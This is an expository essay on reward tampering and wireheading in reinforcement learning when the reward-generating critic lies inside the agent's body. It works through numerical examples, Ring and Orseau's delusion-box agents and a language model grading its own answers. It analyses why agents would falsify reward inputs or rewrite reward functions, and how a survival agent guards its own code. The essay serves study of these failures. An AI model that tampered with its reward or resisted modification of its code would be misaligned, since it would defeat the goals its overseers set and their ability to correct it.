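# Reward tampering when the reward is generated inside the agent's own body

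## What is the critic, and why place it inside the organism?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as a learning system's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. This influence can raise the reward without bringing about what the reward should track. Wireheading is an older, looser name for the same thing. The word comes from experiments in which rats worked to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses it for cases such as a board-game program that interferes with the sensor counting its score.

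In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Discussions of tampering usually assume the reward comes from outside the system, such as from a program on a nearby computer or a human supervisor. An animal has no such outside source. Its brain contains both the circuits that generate reward and the circuits that learn from it, and many robots and programs also contain both parts. Tampering is then a change that the animal or machine makes to itself, so to tell when it has happened, we need to know which part learns and which part generates the reward.

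### The reinforcement-learning loop

In the standard account, an agent and an environment exchange signals at discrete time steps. At step $t$, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, $S_{t+1}$, and returns a number, the reward signal $R_{t+1}$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the reward signals it receives.

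The objective covers the whole future and not only the next number. The agent maximises the expected value of the discounted return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts in full if it arrives on the next step and counts as 8.1 if it arrives two steps after that. An agent may therefore give up a small reward now for a larger one later. A signal stuck at 1 for ever gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If 1 is the highest value the signal can take, no policy can earn more than that, however well it performs the task. An agent that could jam the signal at its ceiling would have nothing further to gain, by this formula, from doing anything else.

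Reward signals come from what Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the critic. Unlike a teacher, the critic only scores the action the agent took and doesn't tell it which action it should have taken. The reward function is the rule the critic uses to turn states into reward signals. Mathematically, it can be almost any rule whose values are bounded real numbers, and the theory doesn't describe the machinery behind it. Barto thinks this abstraction has served the field well, because researchers could develop their algorithms without settling how rewards arise in any special case. It also let them leave out most of what a psychologist would call motivation.

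The usual diagram puts the critic in the environment:

```
+------------------------------------------+
|  ENVIRONMENT                 [ critic ]  |
+------------------------------------------+
     |  states,                   ^
     v  reward signals            |  actions
+------------------------------------------+
|  AGENT                                   |
+------------------------------------------+
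```

The picture is accurate enough for much engineering work. A programmer who wants a backgammon player writes a reward function that gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and ordinarily no move on the board can change that function.

Many agents also contain a component with a confusingly similar name, the "adaptive critic". It learns to estimate $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$, the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, so "value predictor" is a safer name for it. When an action leads to a state with a higher predicted return, the rise in the prediction acts as a reward, so the agent can learn from an early move without waiting for the end of the game. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing this component with the critic. The value predictor is part of the agent and learns during the agent's lifetime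 to forecast the primary signal, which the critic supplies from outside the agent.

Psychologists make a matching distinction between primary and secondary rewards. Food is a primary reward for a dog, and the rattle of the bowl becomes a secondary one because food has so often followed it. If the food stops coming, the rattle gradually stops being rewarding, which shows how experience corrects a mistaken value predictor. Nothing in the loop corrects the critic in the same way, because the agent checks its predictions against the critic's output. A distorted critic will train the value predictor to forecast distorted rewards accurately.

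### Moving the critic into the body

The two-box diagram misleads as soon as one takes the "agent" for a whole animal. No stream of numbers reaches a fox from the woods. In 2004 Barto, Singh and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, redrew the diagram by splitting the environment into an external and an internal part. The critic went into the internal part, and a shaded box marked "organism" enclosed the internal environment together with the agent:

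```
+------------------------------------------+
|  EXTERNAL ENVIRONMENT                    |
+------------------------------------------+
     |  sensations                ^
     v                            |  actions
+=============== ORGANISM =================+
|  INTERNAL ENVIRONMENT        [ critic ]  |
|    |  states,                  ^         |
|    v  reward signals           | decisions
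|  LEARNER                                 |
+==========================================+
```

The bottom box in their drawing, labeled "Agent", is only the component that handles reward-based learning. "Learner" is a better word for it, with "organism" for the whole animal, robot or program. The literature does not reliably distinguish the two. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, state that all reward signals arise inside the agent, while Barto's 2012 chapter places their sources outside it. These claims are consistent because "agent" means the organism in the first text and the learner in the second.

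One reason to place the critic inside the organism is anatomical. An animal's reward signals come from processes in its brain that monitor events in the world, the state of the body (including blood sugar), memories, and accumulated knowledge. "The critic is in an animal's head," as Barto and colleagues put it. They also had an engineering motive. Designers ordinarily write a new reward function for every problem, which amounts to building a new motivational system each time. An animal uses a single motivational system, produced by evolution, for every problem it meets, and a critic built into a robot could in principle work the same way.

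In the new diagram, the learner receives sensations and sends output only through the body's internal environment, so the arrow out of the learner is labeled "decisions". Singh and colleagues explain that the muscles that act on the world belong to the internal environment, and the learner only makes choices, such as deciding to move in a certain way. In his chapter, Barto adds that a decision need not produce movement. It may instead cause the body to secrete a hormone, or adjust some parameter of the organism's own processing.

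The new diagram seems to change nothing of substance for the study of learning algorithms. Barto and Şimşek say in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that it adds structure to the old one without altering it, and every algorithm and theorem of reinforcement learning carries over. But the added structure matters a good deal for tampering, which depends on which parts of the world the learner's output can influence. The old diagram places the critic somewhere in an environment that could be as large as the universe, while in the new one every decision passes through the compartment that contains the critic.

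### What the critic responds to

Once the critic is in the body, the word "reward" becomes ambiguous. Barto borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, for whom rewards are "objects or events that make us come back for more" and reward signals are what reward neurons in the brain produce. A biscuit is a reward, and the number that the critic sends to the learner after the organism eats it is a reward signal. The learner receives only the signal. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that even a pat on the head or a word of praise is an external stimulus that the internal environment converts into some level of primary reward. On this view, all reward signals originate internally, and the ones that people call external are those that an outside event triggers.

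How large a signal the biscuit produces depends on the eater. Barto's chapter therefore writes the state as a pair,

$$s_t = (s_t^{\,i},\, s_t^{\,e}),$$

with an internal component $s^i$ (hunger, hormone levels, arousal) and an external component $s^e$ (the biscuit). The reward function takes both. He draws here on the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who held that motivation arises from the interaction of an internal state with the features of an incentive object, a relation sometimes written as a simple product.

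An experiment that Barto recounts shows how quickly the internal component can act. Rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. When the experimenter later tested them without depriving them of food, they ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that the food was now less rewarding. The pair of states does not fully explain this, because a learner that merely stored a value for each state it had visited would have no value for "sated, in the alley" if it had trained only while hungry. But the result does rule out any account in which the rat responds to the alley alone.

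A bodily decision can raise the reward signal without changing how the reward function works. Suppose, as a toy case, that the critic multiplies hunger by palatability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Food of palatability 0.5 at a hunger of 0.6 yields a signal of 0.3. If the learner can trigger a hormone that raises hunger to 1, the same food yields 0.5, although neither the food nor the organism's nourishment has improved. People do something similar when they take a walk to work up an appetite, and no one considers that wireheading.

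Barto lists three kinds of trigger for reward signals: an external stimulus, such as praise; a stimulus combined with a bodily condition, such as water when the organism is thirsty; and activity of the internal environment alone, such as entertaining a thought or recalling a memory. If the learner has some say over what the organism thinks about, its decisions can affect the critic through processes entirely inside the head.

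The critic may even take its input from what the learner has learned. Barto notes that a robot's current policy, its value predictor and its model of the world can all count as parts of the state on which reward depends, and he welcomes this because it widens the choice of reward functions. Chentanez and colleagues had already built a small case. Their simulated agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and it lives in a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey that makes frightened sounds when the bell rings in the dark with the music on. Changes in light and sound count as salient events. Besides any ordinary reward, the critic issues a reward for surprise, which in simplified notation is

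$$r^{\text{surprise}}_{t+1} = c\,\bigl[1 - P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the agent's own learned prediction of the salient event and $c$ is a constant. The first few times the light comes on, the prediction is poor and the reward is high, so the agent keeps working the switch. As it practises, its prediction improves, the reward fades and it moves on to something harder.

This is a sensible design for curiosity, but it makes the size of the reward depend on the organism's ignorance. An organism that could erase its own predictions could keep earning reward from the same light switch indefinitely. The playroom agent could not do this because its actions only moved the eye, hand and marker and operated objects in the room. The reward function would not have stopped it if it had also had an action that erased what it had learned.

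### Where the learner ends

A critic inside the body is usually still considered outside the learner because of a rule in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, which says that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are all outside the agent. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent can know in detail how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

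Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. If the agent could set its reward to any number, it would have no task to solve.

This "must" is a condition for a well-posed learning problem, not a description of any actual brain or robot, and defining a boundary around the critic does not make it secure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats the same condition as something engineers have to achieve. It says that preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

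The word "arbitrarily" also allows the learner a great deal of influence over its reward. Barto's version for organisms is that the sources of reward lie outside the learner, "so it cannot exert complete control over them". A learner that can shift a hormone level, call up a pleasant memory or send the body to fetch a drug does not set its reward signal at will, so by the textbook rule its critic remains part of the environment. But the learner can still raise the signal without obtaining food, safety or whatever else the critic evolved to register.

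The boundary also need not be fixed. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between what an agent observes and what it does can move as the agent gains control and understanding of its environment. The proposal is about building knowledge in general, but it applies readily to an internal environment. Someone who learns to slow their own heartbeat has turned an observation into something closer to an action. If an organism gained the same control over its critic, then by Sutton and Barto's rule the critic would become part of the learner and could no longer define a task.

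## What counts as tampering when the reward machinery is part of the body?

The body, the learner, and what the learner controls have different boundaries. The skin or casing separates the organism from the world. Within it, a second boundary encloses the learner, which is whatever reward trains. A third marks the limit of what the learner can set at will. For example, everyone's heart is inside their body, but someone who can slow their own heartbeat has control over it that most people lack.

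These boundaries can fall in different places. The critic is inside the skin but outside the learner. A phobia is part of the learner, because the person learned it from experience, but they cannot switch it off. An insulin pump on a patient's belt is outside the skin, but the patient can adjust it with a few button presses, which changes the blood sugar that the critic responds to.

Textbooks disagree about where the agent ends. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter on artificial intelligence, describes an agent as a body together with a controller, which puts the boundary at the skin. Sutton and Barto's rule puts it at the limit of the agent's control. However, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their book, allows different boundaries for different purposes, since a complicated robot may contain many agents at once. Barto adds that an organism might also contain several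 learners, each with its own reward signal, in which case one learner's decisions would be events in another's environment.

*Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) calls the division of an animal into agent, body and environment a modelling choice, to be assessed case by case. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that if a programmer writes everything as a single series of instructions, it may not be obvious which lines are the agent. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, notes that optimal value functions depend on whether a pre-processing step belongs to the agent or the environment, even though the problem is the same either way. A definition of tampering should therefore not depend on where someone draws the agent's boundary. It is safer to ask which cause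 of the reward signal an intervention changes.

### From a meal to a reward signal

When a fox eats a berry, the food stimulates sense organs in its mouth and gut and changes the state of its body. Nerves and hormones carry information about these changes to the critic. The critic applies its rule and sends a reward signal, and the learner adjusts its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering with such a chain into two types. Reward function tampering changes the critic's rule or its output, and their examples include the electrode in a rat's brain and hedonic drugs. Input tampering leaves the rule intact but gives it inaccurate information. Examples they give include virtual reality and a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The table applies their definitions to the whole chain.

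| Link | Intervention | What changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| World event | Eating a ripe fruit | The body gains energy | Not tampering |
| Sense organ | A calorie-free sweetener | The tongue responds as if to sugar | Input tampering |
| Bodily state | A hormone that removes hunger | The need falls but the shortage of food remains | Input tampering |
| Critic's input | A drug that blocks nerves from the stomach | The critic's information no longer matches the body | Input tampering |
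| Critic's rule | A changed set point | The same bodily state produces a different signal | Reward function tampering |
| Reward signal | An electrode, or a drug that acts on the reward circuit | The signal rises whatever the rule's result | Reward function tampering |
| Learning | A drug that strengthens the habit each signal leaves | The learner's response to the signal | Neither |

The last row fits neither type because the process that produces reward is intact. An observer who saw only the resulting habit might still think an electrode had caused it. Drugs appear in three rows because a drug's type depends on where in the chain it acts.

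The sweetener is harder to classify than the table suggests. Barto reports that animals eagerly eat food with no apparent benefit to their tissues, and that some theorists explained food choice by palatability rather than bodily need. If the critic simply rewards sweetness, a sweetener gives it no false information. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the reward function assigns too much reward to some state and the agent merely goes there. An animal that happens on a sweet plant without calories is gaming its critic in this sense. A person who stirs sweetener into coffee comes closer to input tampering, because they have broken the usual link between sweetness and energy. A comparable case from Everitt and colleagues is an agent that puts a picture in front of its own camera.

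A set point is the level at which the body tries to hold some quantity, such as its temperature or energy store. In homeostatic models, the critic rewards any movement towards that level. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives a simulated agent needs $h_k$ for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. The needs combine into a drive $D$, and the reward is the fall in that drive:

$$D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

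One of the agent's actions resets all its needs to zero. Metoyer classifies this as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function reads, not the function itself.

An agent can get the same reward by changing a set point as by falsifying a reading of its internal state. Suppose its energy store is 6, its set point is 10, and its drive is the square of the gap, which is 16. If reward is the reduction in drive, a meal that raises the store to 8 lowers the drive to 4 and gives a reward of 12. A false reading of 10 would give 16, and so would lowering the set point to 6. The false reading is input tampering. Lowering the set point is reward function tampering if the set point is part of the critic's rule, but input tampering if the body stores it as a hormone level that the critic takes as input. One can usually tell the two apart in a program, because an implemented reward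 function takes a definite string of bits and anyone with access can test it on any input. No one can test a brain's critic this way, so some cases in animals may have no definite answer.

Some writers doubt that the distinction is worth making. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards the delusion box, a hypothetical device for rewriting one's own observations, as a precise analogy to the rat's electrode, whereas Everitt and colleagues class the box as input tampering and the electrode as reward function tampering. Hibbard's analogy works for an agent that receives its reward as part of its observations, because such an agent has no separate critic for the false information to pass through. A commenter on *clarifying wireheading terminology* would also group most of these interventions together, arguing that they all result from the system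 treating interference with the chain as a real increase in reward.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, list six targets for tampering: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the mapping that produces observations, the agent's belief, and the procedure that updates the belief. They tested the first four in a small simulated grid where one tile carried out the tampering. Agents that planned far enough ahead went to the tile in all four versions, so tampering was attractive whichever of these targets it affected.

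Whether an agent falsifies the inputs to its reward function or replaces the function itself affects what could discourage the tampering. Everitt and colleagues observe that a reward function with access to the whole history of actions and observations could in principle withhold reward from an agent that falsified its inputs, but it could not punish an agent that had already replaced it. In an animal, the critic might overvalue a meal because it tastes sweet, yet still receive information from the gut that no energy had arrived. If an electrode drives the reward signal directly, the critic's evaluation of the meal no longer affects that signal.

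### A creature that can eat or stimulate itself

A small example lets us compare these options numerically. A creature's critic gives a reward signal of 0.6 for each step in which the creature digests food. The largest possible signal is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The creature can instead stimulate its own reward circuit, which gives a signal of 1 per step but provides no nourishment. It can do only one of these in any step.

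If the creature digests food forever, its return is $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. If it stimulates itself forever, its return is 10, the highest possible. Digesting for even one step before it starts stimulating itself lowers its return to $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$.

The loss of 0.4 is an instance of a general result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. The proof assumes that a tampering action always yields the maximum reward of 1, that no task action yields more than some lower amount $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, and that tampering is available in every state. The optimal agent then always tampers, and an agent that chooses a task action even once loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in expected reward. The result holds for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, so giving future rewards more weight does not make task actions optimal.

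The two types of tampering also differ in how much reward they can produce. Suppose the creature could make its critic always register digestion, even when there was none. The rule would still give only 0.6 per step, no more than real food does. False information can never produce more reward than the rule's maximum output. To reach 1, this creature has to change or bypass the rule, so direct stimulation is reward function tampering.

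### By whose standard?

Calling the creature's stimulation tampering assumes that its critic is supposed to track food. That purpose is not part of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, which specifies the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward function tampering cannot be determined from such a description alone. One must also specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function, and under what conditions it should match the intended one. If we rename digestion "eating roots" and stimulation "eating honey", every number stays the same, but a creature that always chooses honey just prefers it to roots.

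Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, makes the same point with an example in which a person presses a button whenever an AI seems to behave well. The AI's reward depends entirely on the button, so it tricks the person into pressing it. This clearly looks like wireheading. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's makers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, then the AI is doing exactly what they want, with the same software and behaviour.

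In a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads when it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" meant to measure a goal, making the channel fail, instead of moving towards the goal. His example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. It is wireheading if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, but not if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be terrible but wouldn't manipulate a narrow channel. The domes could also grow until they merged around the planet, so some cases in between must be unclear.

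A sweetener affects little more than the tongue, while a feeding tube nourishes the whole body and no one would call it tampering. A brief glucose drip is harder to classify. The critic measures blood sugar, but blood sugar is also fuel, so the drip raises the measurement and provides some of the nourishment the measurement is meant to track.

For a robot, the designer's intention can determine what the critic should measure. An animal has no designer, and the obvious substitute is reproductive fitness. Barto describes computer experiments in which an automated search compared whole reward functions by how well the simulated animals that learned from them scored on a separate measure of fitness. Functions that also rewarded behaviour such as exploration could do better than ones that rewarded only meeting basic needs. So if a fox cub enjoys chasing its sister, the fact that the chase provides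 no food is not enough to show that the cub is tampering.

Barto also expects evolution to attach reward to features whose relation to success stayed fairly constant over many ancestral generations. These relations are a rough equivalent of a designer's intention, so an intervention tampers with the critic if it breaks one of them, such as the relation between sweetness and energy. By this standard, a sweetener counts as tampering even when it benefits a person, for instance by helping them eat less sugar.

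Judging by the organism's own aims can lead to a different answer again. In a comment on Armstrong's earlier post, Gordon Seidoh Worley argues that heroin users often knowingly choose to feel good because they want to. He says they are wireheading by evolution's standard, but from the inside it feels like getting what they want. Armstrong mostly agrees, but replies that at other moments addicts prefer not to have the drug. He adds that he has read the news while knowing before, during and after that he did not want to. If he is right, a person can tamper with their reward by their own standard as well as by evolution's.

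Majha and colleagues try to define vulnerability to wireheading without appealing to anyone's purposes. They call an agent vulnerable if it chooses to behave differently from a counterpart that has no access to its own internal parts. The example creature meets this test because it would eat if stimulation were not an option. But someone who walks to work up an appetite is also using access to their internal state, so in animals the test also covers much ordinary self-management.

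The standard closest to the definition of reward tampering is what the critic evolved or was built to track. The organism's present aims are best judged separately, because an organism can defeat its critic's purpose and still get what it wants. The example creature tampers by the standard of fitness when it stimulates itself, since a creature that never eats leaves no descendants. Whether it also acts against its own aims depends on whether it wants food or the signal that food produces.

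### Does it matter that the critic is inside?

One answer is that moving the critic into the body changes only how we describe it, which is correct for an ideal learner with a fixed set of options. The critic is still outside the learner, and its location doesn't enter into the calculation of the creature's returns. If the critic were in a metal box across the field, sending its signal by radio, and the box had a lever that forced the signal to 1, the returns would still be 10 and 6 as long as the lever was always within reach.

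The critic counts as outside the learner only if the learner cannot completely control it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a language model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward. The model can then choose the grade directly, so the critic's output is no longer outside the learner.

The opposing view is that a critic inside the body creates a different problem, because the learner and critic are parts of one physical thing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, while a real agent is made of parts that can change and can work against each other. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two examples of what these models exclude. An agent may eat a psychedelic mushroom that alters how it thinks, or drop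 an anvil on its own head.

Physical damage can change whether constant stimulation is better than eating. Suppose the creature can survive eight steps in a row without food and gets no reward after it dies. Constant stimulation then returns $10(1 - 0.9^8) \approx 5.7$, which is less than the 6 it would get from eating. If it can survive nine steps, stimulation returns about 6.1 and is again better. But the creature can also alternate between the two. If one step of digestion is enough to restore it, it can stimulate itself for eight steps, eat on the ninth and repeat, for a return of about 9.7. It therefore still has an incentive to tamper, though it has to stop periodically to eat.

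This effect also does not depend on where the critic is, since a creature with its critic in the metal box would starve just as quickly. Putting the critic inside the body, however, exposes it to damage. A hungry animal may eat the mushroom for food and accidentally change its critic's rule. Everitt and colleagues' definition would count this as tampering if the change broke the conditions under which the critic works properly, because the definition does not require intent.

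Internal actions make a clearer difference. The proof that tampering is always optimal assumes that tampering is available in every state. An animal usually has to travel to reach a lever, but a decision that releases a hormone needs no travel or tools. How much of the critic such decisions can affect depends on the organism, and being in the same body does not guarantee access.

Internal actions also have side effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that certain agents have no incentive to tamper with their reward functions, but the proofs assume that the reward function is "private", meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A critic made of living tissue can hardly meet this condition. It uses energy, and a hormone that changes the critic's rule may also act on the heart or the gut. An organism might then have reasons to alter its critic that are unrelated to reward,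 and the proofs do not cover those reasons.

The incentive to tamper also depends on how the body distributes information. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent and its reward function share the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act. An animal that blinded itself to increase the reward from its critic could no longer find food. But the critic also responds to internal conditions, such as blood sugar, that the learner may hardly use to navigate. Falsifying information about those conditions would interfere less with the learner's ability to act, so the incentive to do it is stronger.

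The lack of an outside keeper comes more from being an animal than from having an internal critic. An engineer can service a robot whose critic is inside its casing, and a surgeon can remove an electrode, but no one does either for a fox. Natural selection can correct a faulty critic only over generations, through differences in how many descendants foxes leave, so it doesn't repair the critic of a living fox.

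## What does an agent do if it can rewrite its own inputs?

The example creature knew from the start that it could stimulate itself and how much reward this would bring, but most organisms would have to find that out. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a very capable agent would do once it learned that it could falsify its own observations. They compared four agents that differ only in what they value and concluded that three would deceive themselves.

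### A universal agent with four possible aims

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Such an agent starts without knowing what world it is in, so it considers every computer program $q$ that could be generating its observations and gives each one a prior probability $\rho(q)$. AIXI derives this probability from $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. As observations arrive, the agent discards the programs that disagree with them. No real computer could carry out this procedure, but researchers can use it to ask where an agent's aims would lead if it reasoned perfectly.

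Let $h$ be the history of actions and observations so far, and $|h|$ its length. A utility function $u(h)$ scores the history, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much a score at step $k$ matters to an agent choosing at step $t$. The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value $v_t(ha)$, where

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao),$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha).$$

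The upper equation averages over the observations $o$ that might follow the action, weighting each by how probable the agent thinks it is. The lower one adds the utility of the history reached to the value of the best next action. Because each equation contains the other, the agent in effect works through the whole tree of possible futures. But utility depends only on the history, which contains the agent's observations, and these may not match the state of the world.

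The four agents use the same equations with different utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward $r_t$, between 0 and 1, that arrives as part of each observation | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before |
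| Prediction-seeker | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the agent rules out more possible worlds | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives

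$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent writes the program for $d_t$ as part of its action, and only the rest of the action reaches the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing in it can react to the deception. The box represents any similar shortcut an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward.

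The reward-seeker has an obvious use for the box, which is to replace every reward with 1. It hesitates only because it isn't sure that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability $p$, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its average values per step then satisfy

$$v_{\text{use}} \geq p \cdot 1, \qquad v_{\text{not use}} \leq p\,\bar r + (1-p)\cdot 1.$$

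These bounds are as unfavourable to the box as possible. They assume that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing, and that in a world without a box an agent that didn't try would earn the maximum. Even so, using the box is better whenever $p > p\,\bar r + 1 - p$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box by the time $p$ passes $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. An agent that is already doing well needs more evidence, but it doesn't need certainty as long as $\bar r$ is below 1. The threshold is lower under the less pessimistic assumption that honest behaviour earns $\bar r$ whether or not the box exists. The agent then uses the box once $p$ exceeds $\bar r$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

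Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $p$ to get as high as their argument needs. LessWrong's wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised the same basic worry before their paper, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

In a small simulation, Aslanides (2016, *AIXIJS*) put a simplified version of the universal agent in a maze with a hidden reward dispenser. One tile altered the agent's sensors so that every later observation carried a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent could plan six steps ahead, so it searched for the dispenser until the tile came within six steps, and then went straight to the tile. Afterwards it did nothing useful, because every action earned the same reward.

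The goal-seeker uses the box to fake evidence that it has reached its goal. Because its utility halves with each step of delay, it does this whenever faking the evidence is sufficiently faster than producing it honestly. Suppose the shortest convincing string of observations takes $f$ steps and the honest route takes $l$ steps. Using the box has an expected utility of at least $p \cdot 2^{-f}$, and the honest route at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent is sure to use the box once $p > 2^{f-l}$. If the goal is to see the view from a summit, and the climb takes ten steps but faking it takes seven, the threshold is $2^{-3}$, or 0.125. An agent with a slow goal can therefore try the box on quite weak evidence.

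A prediction-seeker has reason to use a delusion box because fake observations are easy to predict. The argument relies on a rule of thumb that a predictor makes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes in learning a world $q$, since each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. Learning that the world contains some delusion box requires fewer mistakes than learning exactly which world it is. If worlds with a box have a combined prior probability of $2^{-10}$, and the true world has a prior probability of $2^{-100}$, the agent needs roughly 10 mistakes to discover the box and 100 to identify the true world. It therefore finds the box first, and can then feed itself a constant signal that it predicts without error.

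The knowledge-seeker is the exception, because fake observations can teach it at most that its world contains a box. Every world with a box would allow the same fakes, so to rule out more worlds the agent has to observe the inner environment, which the box would hide. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it may still try it occasionally.

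Aslanides found that knowledge-seeking agents that favoured the least predictable observations got stuck in front of a source of random noise and stopped exploring. Another version, which valued the information it expected to gain about the world, explored normally. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker also prefers unpredictable inputs, so it might use the box after all if the box contained a real source of randomness. The box in their paper only runs programs that the agent has written.

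The agents also differ in how much of the world they can still observe after tampering. The reward-seeker's observation has two parts, the reward and everything else, and it needs to falsify only the reward. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about its surroundings. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, which leaves them blind to their surroundings, and Ring and Orseau think this is closer to human drug use. In an organism, forcing the reward to 1 would be like putting an electrode on the critic's output, which can leave sight and hearing intact.

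### When the agent's code is part of the world

So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can harm them. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), describes an agent that can modify its own code, which the environment can read but not change. The paper introduces an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered a reward larger than it could get any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, since by assumption nothing else is worth as much. But if it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to get more. In this setting an agent can in effect die by becoming something that no longer pursues its utility.

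*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* goes further and lets the environment change the code as well. At each step the agent sends out a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposed version of its own code for the next step. The environment returns an observation together with the code $c$ that will actually run next. The value of an action becomes

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=(o'',\,c)} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\bigr],$$

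where $o''$ is the ordinary part of the observation and $h' = hao$ is the extended history. The earlier equations assumed that the agent would always choose the best next action. This one uses $c(h')$, the action that the returned code would choose, however bad it may be. The agent therefore has to consider what could happen to its own code.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, they allow only one kind of damage, in which the environment replaces the reward-seeker's code with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. They also assume that the reward-seeker can falsify its reward and still receive information about the true one.

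Under these conditions, the reward-seeker keeps the box set to 1, so its reward is 1 at every step while its code is intact. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. The survival agent's utility function assigns the same values in both cases. Since the two agents also look equally far ahead, their optimal behaviour is identical.

A reward-seeker with a delusion box can remain active. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it can devote all its other actions to staying intact, which requires accurate information about threats. But it may not keep learning forever. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. A survival agent that thinks this is likely enough will never take that action again, so it would never find out if the action had become safe.

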